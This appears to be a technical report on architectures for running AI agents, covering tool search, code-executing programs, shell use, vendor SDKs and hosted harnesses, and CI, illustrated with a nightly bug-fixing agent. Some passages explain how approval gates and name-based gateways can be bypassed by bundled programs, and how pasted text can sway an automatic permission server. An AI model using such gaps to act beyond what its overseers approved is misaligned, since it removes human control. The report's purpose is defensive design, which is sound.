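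Reported savings depend heavily on what the vendor measured. Anthropic's 85% figure compares the context before any work begins, which is about 77,000 tokens with more than fifty tools loaded and 8,700 with tool search. OpenAI measured complete tasks, running GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, with all 36 servers switched on. Tool search reduced total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. Spring's *Smart Tool Selection* (2025) reports savings of 34% to 64% in preliminary tests of tool search for Java programs, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For a whole task, a saving of about half is a more realistic expectation than 85%.

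Anthropic also reported better accuracy on its internal MCP tests. With tool search, Opus 4 rose from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model improved less, and OpenAI's later test showed no gain, so long tool lists may hurt recent models' accuracy less. But the three results come from different tests, so they aren't enough to confirm this.

Search can also fail. In Anthropic's version, a query that matches nothing returns an empty list without an error, and the model may conclude that no suitable tool exists. Developers therefore need to write tool descriptions using words a model is likely to search for. Copilot chooses some tools in advance by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. GitHub reports that, in real use, this method had the needed tool already loaded for 72% of calls, up from 19%. Anthropic advises against tool search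 for agents with fewer than ten tools.

### Programs that call tools

In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai (2025), writing for Cloudflare, argue that models are better at writing code that calls tools than at calling tools directly. Models have seen code from millions of real projects, they say, but have seen tool calls only in examples that developers made up for training. Their software therefore turns the tools of every connected MCP server into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool that runs code.

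The training argument has weakened since then, because model makers now train on many real tool calls, as Anthropic does with its own schemas. The argument about intermediate results doesn't depend on training, because however good a model becomes at tool calls, it still has to read the 50,000-token document and write it out again.

Varda and Pai don't want to replace MCP, since their programs still reach every service through it. The dispute over programs is mostly about what goes into the model's context, and either approach can use the same MCP servers.

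Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, proposes a similar design with a built-in form of tool search. The harness creates a folder for each server and a file for each tool. The agent lists the folders, reads the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools. For one example, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript into a sales database, Anthropic puts the saving at 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

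Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude can call tools from code through Anthropic's API. Claude writes a Python program, which runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the API sends the call to the developer's application with a label identifying the program that made it. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the program. Claude sees only the program's final output.

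OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same exchange, with programs in JavaScript. OpenAI lets a program call MCP tools, while Anthropic's programs can't call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector, so a developer has to connect to those servers another way. OpenAI has since built tool search and programmatic calling into its hosted harness, which it released in September 2026 and describes in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026).

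Anthropic's measurements show where programs help:

| Work | Effect of programmatic calling |
|---|---|
| Complex research tasks (2025) | 37% fewer tokens |
| Project-management benchmark with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, 11% better performance on average |
| Customer-service benchmark, one or two calls per turn | About 8% higher cost, same scores |

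Fixing a bug should be like the customer-service case for the nightly agent, since it has to reason about each result before going on. Writing a program would help more if the agent had to search two hundred test logs for one error message. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes a similar pattern in CodeAct, a 2024 system whose models acted by writing code. CodeAct beat ordinary tool calls on tasks that needed several tools, mostly where calls could run in parallel or use one another's results.

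A service can also run the programs itself. Carey's *Code Mode* presents an MCP server for Cloudflare's whole API, which has more than 2,500 operations. The server offers two tools. The agent uses `search` to run a program that finds the operations it needs in the API's description, and `execute` to run a program that uses them. The two definitions take about 1,000 tokens, while one tool per operation would take 1.17 million, more than the largest context windows can hold. These figures don't measure how often agents succeed. Carey later reported thousands of requests per second, so the design can handle heavy use.

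Programs can also keep private data away from the model. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. The harness replaces each email address with a placeholder before the model sees it, then restores the real address in the next tool call. But a model can't notice anything odd in data it never reads. For example, if a program adds up invoices and counts every unreadable amount as zero, the total will look normal.

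### The command line

Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. A shell already has much of what the other designs add. Most command-line programs print usage instructions when run with `--help`, so the agent can look up a command when it needs it. The agent can also use one command to filter the output of another. For example, `pytest | grep FAILED` shows the nightly agent only the lines that name failing tests.

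Anthropic replies that many agents don't have a shell. An assistant in a web page or phone app often can't run commands, but it can reach a remote MCP server. Command-line programs also each handle sign-in differently, usually with a credential file on disk, which suits a developer's laptop better than a service with thousands of users. Carey adds that an attacker can do much more with a shell than with a small sandbox. Anthropic expects well-developed services to offer an API, a command-line program and an MCP server, each for different users.

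The nightly agent runs on a machine that needs a shell for the tests anyway, so most of these objections don't apply to it. The team could reasonably use the code host's command-line program and drop one MCP server.

### Tests on the same tasks

The most useful comparison for office work is Microsoft's *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a widely used shell. It tested two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the same tasks and changed only how the agents could act. The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm with four online services and 17 artificial colleagues, and its 174 tasks give partial credit at checkpoints. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and a language model scores the results against a list of criteria.

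| Benchmark and model | Typed tools | Programmatic calling | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% (945,000 tokens) | 52.9% (406,000) | 69.4% (264,000) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% (465,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 67.1% (377,000) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% (397,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 48.5% (215,000) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% (328,000) | 37.8% (256,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |

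Bash had the highest score in every row and the lowest estimated cost in three of them. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5's estimated cost was slightly lower with programmatic calling. Giving the agents typed tools as well as Bash did not detectably improve the score. Programmatic calling always used fewer tokens than typed calls, but it clearly raised the score in only one case.

These results are strong evidence that a shell is worth having but weaker evidence against typed calls themselves, because an agent with Bash can do almost anything the computer allows, while the others can use only the tools on their list. TheAgentCompany has no such list, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools. Bash led by 22 to 25 points on that benchmark, but by only 5 to 7 points on APEX-Agents, which comes with its own tools. Some of the larger lead may be due to tools missing from their list. A shell may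 also help more with coding and moving between applications than with professional judgement, as Mak and colleagues suggest.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed this difference by giving six models the same possible actions, written either as MCP tools or as shell commands, and running them through the same software. The better format depended on the model and the task. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in a simulated shop. MCP used 54,900 more tokens per task than commands in the household and 35,000 fewer in the shop.

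In some of the failures, the model chose a valid action but expressed it wrongly. When Shi and colleagues kept the choice fixed and asked the model to correct only the expression, scores rose by up to nine points. They tested this repair with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models in the study are small or fairly old, so the effects may differ in size on current ones. Still, the reversals are a good reason to distrust any general claim that one format is better.

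The harness can matter even more, according to *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tested seven harnesses and five models on one software task. With the same model, GLM-5.2, and the same MCP interface, the task took about 46,000 tokens in a harness called Hermes and 260,000 in Claude Code. Hermes loaded 7 tool definitions and Claude Code loaded 74. Claude Code read 99% of its tokens from the cache, so the difference in cost would be smaller. A smaller model, Qwen 27B, used 66,000 tokens in Hermes but 2.4 million in Codex, where it made 108 calls. Results from one task may not generalize, but they give teams a reason to check how many tool definitions their harness loads before blaming MCP for a large bill.

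Agents still fail many tasks after they are connected to MCP servers. Scale AI's *Open-Sourcing MCP-Atlas* describes a benchmark of multi-step tasks on real servers, with real errors. Scale AI keeps 500 of the tasks private so that developers can't tune their models to them. At first, the best models failed nearly half of the tasks. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 67.2%, up from 60.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 also scored 54.6% on Toolathlon, where an agent might have to collect homework from emails, grade it and enter the marks in a spreadsheet. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, so these scores record past progress and don't show what agents can do now.

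GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on MCP-Atlas with and without tool search, which suggests that the long list of tools was not the main reason it failed. Such tasks may also be hard because they need several calls that depend on each other. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that most tasks in MCP-Bench, which has 28 servers, need several calls even on a single server, and that later calls often depend on earlier results or on another server. The study compares an ordinary MCP agent with one that writes programs, and it counts a whole program as one turn, so comparing turns would favour the second agent even if both did the same amount of work.

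### What a program can hide

A program that calls tools needs a sandbox that limits what it can reach and how long it can run. Anthropic warns that this adds running costs and security concerns that calling tools one at a time avoids. Cloudflare and OpenAI reduce the burden by running each program in a fresh, lightweight JavaScript environment without direct internet access. Varda and Pai report that Cloudflare's environment starts in a few milliseconds.

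Approval is harder to solve. Suppose the nightly agent asks to run this:

```python
for b in await list_branches({"merged": True}):
    await delete_branch({"name": b})
```

An engineer who approves the program doesn't know how many branches it will delete, or which ones, because the program builds the list when it runs. Shell commands have the same problem. In Mak and colleagues' tests, approving one Bash call usually meant approving several actions, because a typical call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands and about two thirds of the calls on APEX-Agents contained a loop or a condition.

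Programmatic tool calling can still let a person approve each call separately. Every call to one of the developer's own tools goes through the developer's application, which can stop at each `delete_branch` call and ask for approval. OpenAI can also pause a program until someone approves a call to an MCP tool. These checks bring back some of the waiting that programs were meant to avoid, but they don't bring back the extra token use.

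Cloudflare's server doesn't give the client this opportunity, because the program runs on Cloudflare's side. A gateway that blocks tools by name, as the team's did for deleting branches, would receive only a call to `execute` and would have to inspect the program to determine what it does. Control then depends mainly on the permissions the user granted when connecting the agent.

Partial failure is also easy to miss. Suppose a program is commenting on forty issues and stops at the twenty-third because the issue tracker is slow. In Anthropic's version, a call that gets no answer within about four minutes raises an error inside the program, and Claude typically tries again. The first twenty-two comments now exist, and the twenty-third may too if the tracker finished late. Unless the program recorded its progress, a second run will post duplicates. A program that ignores errors is worse, because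 it can print "Done" after posting half of the comments.

Mak and colleagues found some evidence that models struggle to write programs that call tools. On TheAgentCompany, 93.3% of separate typed calls succeeded, but only 65.2% of programs did. A program made about two typed calls. If each succeeded 93.3% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed about 87% of the time, so the extra calls explain only part of the drop. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble coordinating calls and handling errors partway through a program. The agents often recovered, since their final scores were at worst slightly lower than with typed calls.

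OpenAI advises using programs to gather and filter information, and separate calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval. It also recommends making tools idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. The nightly agent could follow this advice by searching its test logs with a program and opening the pull request with a separate call. If the search fails halfway, the agent can run it again.

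## The case for the model maker's own agent software: SDKs and hosted harnesses

The nightly agent needs software to run its loop, called a harness, whether it makes separate calls, writes programs or works in a shell. The team can write the harness itself or use one from the company that made the model. OpenAI and Anthropic offer harnesses as code libraries and hosted services. They argue that people who build the harness alongside the model get more out of the model, and that other developers can then stop reworking their own harness at every release.

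### The vendors' argument

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness to address this. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets only added overhead. A team with its own harness would have had to find the problem, fix it, and later notice that the fix was no longer needed.

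This is good evidence that harnesses go out of date, but weaker evidence that everyone should use the vendor's, because a harness with few such fixes has little that can become outdated. A harness as small as Mini-SWE-Agent, for example, would have had no resets to remove.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) argues that frameworks designed for any model leave some of a leading model's ability unused, and that OpenAI's harness makes long tasks more reliable because it runs them in the way OpenAI's models work best. OpenAI published no measurements with this claim. The comparison of seven harnesses offers some indirect support, since on its one task Qwen 27B used far more tokens in OpenAI's Codex than in Hermes. A harness built around one company's models can evidently suit another company's badly. But the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI's own models do better in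 Codex than in other harnesses.

The other argument for a hosted harness is that it saves labour. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) argues that the infrastructure around the loop, such as hosting, storage and isolation, separates a prototype from a working product. The company Every ran dozens of agents, built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, on rented virtual machines. Its engineers had to watch them, repair crashes and renew expired tokens, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Every's own account. Every then moved to Anthropic's hosted service, but it also replaced many individual agents with one shared agent, which would have saved some work on any platform.

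Most of the numbers in the vendors' announcements come from customers the vendors selected. The best known is from Ciridae, whose chief technology officer told OpenAI that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on the hosted service and that latency fell by a factor of four. Nobody outside Ciridae knows what the evaluation measured or how many tasks it had. If it had fifty tasks, each scored pass or fail, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eleven. Ciridae also got better support for subagents, so the gain may come from dividing the work differently. Anthropic reports that an early prototype at Notion cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes. Such reports are a reason to try the software on one's own tasks, but without a control they can't be used to predict the result.

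### Three degrees of delegation

A team can let a vendor run the agent loop and still control the machine where commands run, so vendors' products differ in how much they handle.

| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Where commands run | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | The team's program | A sandbox the team chooses | Agents SDK |
| Hosted harness, own sandbox | The vendor | The team's machine or a sandbox provider's | Agents API, self-hosted environment |
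| Full service | The vendor | The vendor's sandbox | Agents API, OpenAI-hosted environment |

If the nightly agent's team uses the library, it must keep its own server up throughout the run. If the team combines a hosted harness with its own sandbox, it can still run the tests beside a private database. With the full service, the team supplies little more than a request and the files. OpenAI rates the integration effort as low for the Agents API, medium for the Agents SDK and high for the Responses API, its interface for calling models directly.

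OpenAI has argued for more than one of these arrangements. In April 2026, when it revised the Agents SDK, it wrote that managed services simplify deployment but limit where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. In September it released a managed service and tried to address that criticism by letting developers choose the sandbox.

### OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is a library for Python and TypeScript. In Python, the nightly agent might look like this, with the imports left out:

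```python
agent = SandboxAgent(
    name="Nightly fixer",
    model="gpt-6-astra",
    instructions="Read task.md, then work in repo/.",
    default_manifest=Manifest(entries={
        "repo": GitRepo(repo="example/billing", ref="main"),
        "task.md": File(content=b"Run the tests. Fix one failure."),
    }),
)

result = await Runner.run(
    agent,
    "Do tonight's task.",
    max_turns=60,
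    run_config=RunConfig(
        sandbox=SandboxRunConfig(client=sandbox_client)),
)
```

`Runner.run` runs the loop, and the sixty-turn limit applies to model responses. One response can lead to several commands in the sandbox, so the limit caps how often the agent can reconsider but only loosely restricts how much computing it does.

The manifest describes what a new workspace contains, which can include files, code repositories, output folders and outside storage. Its paths must stay inside the workspace, so the same manifest works on a laptop and with a hosted provider. The sandbox client determines the provider. A developer can start with Docker, a common program for running isolated containers, and later move to a hosted provider by changing the client and its options, while the agent and manifest stay the same.

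According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a sandbox agent has three default capabilities: editing files, running shell commands and compacting long conversations. If the developer supplies a list of capabilities, it replaces the defaults. A developer who lists only the shell therefore also switches off compaction, and may not notice until a long run fills the context window.

**Separating the harness from the sandbox.** The April revision made it easier to run the harness on one machine and the agent's commands on another. The harness runs the loop, handles approvals, and stores the trace and state, while the sandbox holds the files and runs the code. OpenAI considers a single container acceptable for both in a prototype, but code written by the model then runs next to the software that supervises it, and one crash can stop both.

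Anthropic at first kept the session, harness and sandbox of its hosted service in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session got stuck, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container, because all three looked the same from outside. They usually could not open a shell inside the container to find out, because it often held a customer's data.

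In the new design, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and some input and receiving text. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes Claude an error, as it would for any failed tool call. If Claude tries again, the service can create a new container. The harness can also be replaced, because it writes each event to a log stored elsewhere. After a crash, a new copy can read the log and continue from the last event.

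The separation also made the service faster. The model no longer has to wait for a container before it starts, and a session gets a container only if it needs one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. These figures compare Anthropic's new service with its old one, and a team whose harness already runs outside the sandbox would not have this delay to remove.

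**Saving and restoring.** The Agents SDK saves three kinds of state, which restore different things:

| Saved state | What it contains | In the nightly run |
|---|---|---|
| `RunState` | Model messages, tool state, pending approvals and the active agent | The agent has read the error and wants to open a pull request |
| Session state | The information needed to reconnect to an existing sandbox | The address of the container with the edited code |
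| Snapshot | The contents of the workspace | A copy of the edited code |

When a run begins, the SDK looks for a sandbox in a fixed order. If the developer passes in a live one, it uses that. If not, it reconnects from the state stored in `RunState` or, failing that, from session state the developer supplies separately. Otherwise, it creates a new workspace, which can start from a snapshot. So if the container expires while the nightly agent waits for approval, the SDK can put the edited files into a new container, and the agent can continue from its last checkpoint.

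Anything the agent did after the checkpoint is lost. Snapshots also leave out mounted remote storage, and they save files but not running processes, so a test server would have to be restarted. The machine that runs the harness can also crash. Temporal, which sells a product for this problem, warns that the sandbox, the conversation and the work can all disappear with the host process. `RunState` helps only if the team's program had already saved it to storage that survives the crash.

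The SDK can also save what the agent learns from one night to the next. When a sandbox session closes, the memory feature summarises the conversation and merges anything useful into files that later runs can search. The nightly agent might record that all rounding goes through one shared function. A later run starts with a short summary of these files and reads the details when they seem relevant. The team has to preserve the memory folder between runs, for example in a snapshot, or the agent starts each night without these notes.

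**Approvals.** A developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the SDK returns the pending call and the run's state. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the application can store this state, wait as long as necessary, record a decision and resume the same run. For example, if the nightly agent requested a deletion at 3 a.m., an engineer could approve it at 9 a.m.

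The SDK's automatic checks, called guardrails, don't cover every step of a run. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the first agent hands the work to another, neither kind checks the tool calls in between. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check on the tool that causes the side effect.

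### One session in the Agents API

The Agents API, which is in public beta, offers the Codex harness as a service. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes its four parts. The agent is a configuration of a model, instructions and tools. The environment is an optional computer that the agent works on. A session is a lasting instance of the agent, and events are the messages that pass between the session and the application. OpenAI charges for tokens, tools and its own sandboxes but adds no fee for the harness.

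A nightly run in the team's own sandbox would go like this:

1. Just before two o'clock, the team's program creates a session and stores its ID. The environment's type is `self_hosted`, because the tests need a database on the team's private network.
2. The program starts a container and runs an executor in it, a small program that carries out commands for the harness. The executor opens the connection to OpenAI, so the team doesn't have to let incoming connections through its firewall. Work begins once the session has both an environment and a task.
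3. The harness calls the model and sends each command to the executor, which returns the output. Events report progress as it happens. OpenAI saves the messages and tool calls as items, which the program can retrieve later.
4. The agent calls `post_message`, a function in the team's own program. The session's status changes to `requires_action`. The program runs the function and returns the result, labelled with the IDs of the turn and the call.
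5. The turn ends as completed, failed or cancelled.
6. At nine, an engineer reads the pull request and decides that the fix should also cover refunds. She sends this to the same session, and the agent begins a new turn with the earlier conversation intact. If it had still been working, her message would have redirected the current turn.

OpenAI's Agents SDK and Agents API define "turn" differently. In the SDK, a turn is one response from the model. In the API, it is all the work that follows a message, which may include hundreds of responses. A team that moves between the two would need to check its limits and usage figures before reusing them.

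The program has to inspect the results of a completed turn, because the agent may not have fixed the bug and, OpenAI warns, some tool calls may have failed. If the event stream breaks, OpenAI does not replay the missed events when the program reconnects. The program has to fetch the saved items, which restores the finished work but not every intermediate update. OpenAI recommends giving each message an idempotency key, a unique label that the program stores before sending the message. If the engineer's message times out, the program can send it again under the same key.

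The session outlasts the container attached to it. If the team deleted the container at four in the morning, the agent would still have the conversation at nine but not the edited files. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, reusing the environment's ID in a new container does not restore the files, so the team needs a snapshot or permanent storage to keep them. In this example the pull request contains the important edits, but any unfinished work would be lost.

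With OpenAI's own sandbox, the team has less to manage. When a turn completes, OpenAI makes permanent copies of the files saved under `/workspace/outputs`, which the team can download even after the sandbox has expired. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals, and developers can't change that limit. Outbound internet access is on by default. The nightly agent only needs to reach a few known services, so the team should switch to the restricted setting, which accepts a list of up to a hundred exact host names.

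The Agents API and Anthropic's hosted service can also start sessions on a schedule. A team could therefore rely on one vendor for the model, the loop, the sandbox, the saved conversation and the timer. The team would have very little to build, but an outage at that vendor could stop both the nightly run and the system meant to detect that the run hadn't started.

### Long conversations and subagents

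The hosted harness compacts long conversations without any code from the developer, who therefore has little control over what it leaves out. Suppose the agent reads a comment early in the night saying that two customers need a special rounding rule. If the compacted history omits this, the agent may later mistake the rule for a bug and change it.

Anthropic acknowledges that no one can reliably predict which tokens a later step will need, so it keeps the full log of events outside the context window. The harness can fetch part of this log, such as the events just before a certain edit, and put it back in the context window. This allows details missing from a bad summary to be recovered, provided that the model or harness detects that something is missing.

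Subagents reduce the need for compaction, because each has its own context window. Suppose the nightly agent has to search three logs of 60,000 tokens each. If it reads them all itself, it adds 180,000 tokens to its context. If three subagents each read one log and return 500 tokens, the main agent adds only 1,500. Total token use doesn't fall nearly as much, because the subagents still have to read the logs.

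When a developer turns on subagents in the Agents API, the harness gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt them. Up to six can run at once by default. OpenAI recommends subagents for independent work and advises keeping short or dependent steps in the main agent. All the agents in a session share one file system, so two subagents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes unless they coordinate.

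Subagents inherit the main agent's MCP tools, along with their credentials, but cannot call functions in the developer's application. So if the team wants only the main agent to post to the chat during the nightly run, it can provide posting as a function in its own program rather than through an MCP server, which any subagent could use.

### How the makers compare

Anthropic's products follow the same pattern. The Claude Agent SDK is a library that contains Claude Code's harness, and Claude Managed Agents is the hosted service. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* uses almost the same four concepts as OpenAI: agent, environment, session and events. The service was still in beta in December 2026.

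| | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenAI Agents API | Claude Agent SDK | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the loop | The developer's application | OpenAI | The developer's application | Anthropic |
| Models | OpenAI's, and others through an adapter | OpenAI's | Claude | Claude |
| Saved state | Run state, sandbox state and snapshots, in storage the developer chooses | Session, turns and items at OpenAI | Session on local disk or external storage | Event log, sandbox state and outputs at Anthropic |
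| Approvals | The run pauses, and the application decides | The application controls its own functions; a reviewer agent is optional | Rules, then a function the developer writes | A policy for each tool |

The models row has changed most recently. In May, Anthropic began letting customers supply their own sandboxes while it ran the rest of the service. On 12 November it announced a private beta in which customers run all of the service except the model (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). They operate the server, the database and the workers that execute commands. Vonk (2026) points out in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that existing agents don't need rewriting because the API stays the same. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) adds that customers of this version can choose another company's model.

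In the Claude Agent SDK, a rule that denies a tool call holds even if the developer has turned off permission prompts or a hook (custom code that runs before the call) has allowed it. A team can therefore forbid deletions in one place and rely on that rule whatever its other settings. If a rule requires approval, the SDK passes the decision to a function in the developer's application.

In Managed Agents, each tool has one of three policies, which Anthropic's *Permission policies* calls `always_allow`, `always_ask` and `auto`. With `auto`, Anthropic's server examines every call in context and allows it, denies it or asks a person. The application can't overrule a denial. The server treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, so if a team copies a stranger's bug report into one, the server may allow a call it would otherwise have stopped.

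By default, the nightly agent's built-in tools, including the shell, run without approval, while its MCP tools always require it. The agent could run any command in its sandbox at two in the morning, but would have to wait for somebody's approval before posting "Tests pass again" through the chat company's MCP server. Anthropic chose the MCP default so that tools a server adds later do not run without approval. For an unattended run, the team has to set a policy for each tool beforehand.

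OpenAI offers a reviewer agent for such decisions. When the main agent requests an action outside its sandbox's limits, OpenAI can send the request to the reviewer instead of to a person. The reviewer can approve or refuse the action but can't widen the sandbox's permissions. Applications built with the Agents SDK don't get the reviewer automatically, so their developers have to add one.

GitHub's Copilot SDK keeps its state in a log on disk. It saves complete messages and tool results, replays them when a session resumes, and discards the text fragments it streamed to the screen. Google's Agent Development Kit and Microsoft's Agent Framework are also libraries, and both are open source and run inside the developer's application. They accept models from several companies, so they suit teams that expect to change models often.

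### Lock-in

A team that builds on a vendor's harness may find it hard to leave. The vendors reply that much of the system is portable, which is true of some parts. The code host's and chat company's MCP servers work with any harness that supports the protocol. Sandboxes are also fairly easy to replace. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* gives instructions for ten outside providers, and a team can use its own laptop or container. The team can keep its tests and repository wherever it likes.

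The open-source Codex harness is a more limited answer. Anyone can read the code that coordinates the model, tools and context, and a team could run it on its own. But the Agents API also stores sessions, recovers from failures and runs many agents at once, and a team that left would have to build or buy replacements for these services. It would also have to convert its old conversations, and another company's model can't use the encrypted item that Codex uses for compacted history.

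The Agents SDK can work with more than a hundred other models through an adapter called LiteLLM. OpenAgents (2026), a competitor, calls this "provider-agnostic in theory" and writes that the SDK works best with OpenAI's own interface. The vendors' main argument is that a harness works better with the model it was designed for. If they are right, a team that keeps the harness but changes the model loses that benefit. The same applies to self-hosted Managed Agents with another company's model, since Anthropic tuned the harness for Claude.

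Self-hosting is in private beta, and customers get access through Anthropic's account team. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A small team with no one on call at night might find that deadline harder to accept than depending on the hosted service.

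Lock-in is a minor risk for the nightly agent. Each night starts a new conversation, the instructions fit on a page, and the agent uses two outside services. The team could probably move to another vendor in days, and could check this by occasionally running the same job on a second system. Moving would be a much larger project for a company with thousands of sessions that last for weeks, its own approval screens and code that depends on one vendor's events.

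### Changes the team did not choose

Vendors continually improve their harnesses, but an update can also break something. With a library, the team can avoid unexpected changes by pinning the version. OpenAI's launch example installs the Agents SDK with the requirement `>=0.14.0`, which accepts any later release. A team that wants the nightly run to behave the same way next month should use `==0.14.0` and upgrade when it has time to test.

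A hosted harness gives the team less control. OpenAI promises "versioned access" to new capabilities with each model launch, but doesn't say in its announcement how long an old version will remain available. Anthropic puts dates in the names of its beta interface and its built-in toolset, so a program can keep using a known format. But the agent's behaviour can still change, because Anthropic designed the interfaces of Managed Agents so that its engineers could replace the harness behind them without customers having to change their code. The harness could start compacting the nightly agent's history differently, for example, even if the agent's requests stayed the same.

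If a developer edits a saved agent, OpenAI applies the edit only to new sessions, and Anthropic lets running sessions keep their tool settings. An engineer can therefore change the nightly agent's tools without disrupting a run in progress. Neither company promises the same protection from its own updates to the harness.

Software can change even in a self-hosted sandbox. OpenAI tells developers to install the executor from a release channel named `alpha`, so a container that reinstalls it every night may get a new version on any night. The team can avoid this by installing it once and reusing the image. The best protection against changes on the vendor's side is to run the agent every week on a set of old bugs with known fixes and check whether it still solves as many.

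A team that never changes its harness, on the other hand, may keep something like Anthropic's context resets long after they stop being useful. It also has to find out for itself when a new model needs different treatment. Frequent updates make most sense for a team that can test them. Without tests, it can't tell whether an update helped or whether its old version has fallen behind.

### Runs that wait for the application

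A run in OpenAI's hosted harness can stall if the team's server is down when the nightly agent calls `post_message`. In Managed Agents, a request for approval stays pending indefinitely.

No work is lost during the wait. According to OpenAI, when the team's program restarts, it can retrieve the session and find the pending call in a list named `required_actions`. It needs the session's ID, which it should have stored, but it can also list all the sessions in the project. A webhook can alert the program that a session needs attention, but not while the server receiving the webhook is down.

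If a task needs the team's sandbox and the executor isn't connected, OpenAI waits up to five minutes and then rejects the task. Connecting the executor later does not restart the task. So if the container takes six minutes to start, the agent does nothing that night unless the team's program notices the failure and resubmits the task. If the executor disconnects during a turn, the command it was running can fail while the turn still ends as completed.

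The team can avoid some of these waits by using remote MCP servers, which OpenAI's harness calls directly. The nightly agent could then post to the chat even if the team's own server were down. But the function in the team's program was also a convenient place to check each message before posting it. If the team moves the tool to MCP, it has to put that check somewhere else, such as in the chat company's permissions or a gateway, or accept that the agent can post unchecked messages.

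## The case for running agents inside continuous integration

Most software teams already have a CI service that runs their tests whenever somebody changes the code. The service can start a job at a set time, give it a clean machine and the passwords it needs, stop it if it takes too long, and save its output. The team also reviews pull requests before merging them. An unattended coding agent needs all of this, so supporters argue that a team can run one as an ordinary CI job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) makes this case for GitHub Actions, the code host's built-in CI service.

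Running the nightly agent in CI would also remove a weakness of the hosted harness, where a run can stall because the team's own server is down. In CI, the harness, code and tests can all be on one machine that exists only for that job.

### Events, jobs and runners

In GitHub Actions, a team describes its automation in YAML workflow files, which it keeps in the repository with the code. YAML is a configuration format that uses indentation to show structure. A workflow starts in response to an event, such as a new pull request, a comment on an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) or a set time of day.

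A workflow contains one or more jobs, and a job is a list of steps. Each step runs either a shell command or an action, which is a packaged step published for others to use. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub normally supplies a new virtual machine for each job and discards it afterwards, so files left over from one run can't affect the next run's tests. A job must therefore copy any files worth keeping off the machine before it ends. It can save them as artifacts, which people and later jobs can download, or in a cache, which later runs can load to avoid repeating slow work such as installing libraries.

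Each job also receives a temporary token for the repository, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the workflow file can set what the token allows. With `contents: read`, for example, a job can copy the code but can't change it. Keys for other services go in a secret store, and the workflow file lists which ones each step receives.

CI normally runs scripts that do the same thing every time, while an agent may take different steps on each run. GitHub's FAQ on agents in CI therefore recommends ordinary scripts for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that needs interpretation, such as investigating a failure or proposing a fix.

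### A coding agent as one step

The simplest way to run an agent in CI is to install it and give it a prompt on the command line. Claude Code does this with `claude -p` and Codex with `codex exec`. Both work through the task without a user at the keyboard and then exit. The nightly agent could look like this:

```yaml
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 2 * * *"
permissions:
  contents: write
  pull-requests: write
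jobs:
  fix:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 45
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
      - run: npm install -g @anthropic-ai/claude-code
      - run: >
          claude -p "Run the billing tests, fix one failure
          and open a pull request." --allowedTools "Bash,Edit"
        env:
          ANTHROPIC_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
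          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
```

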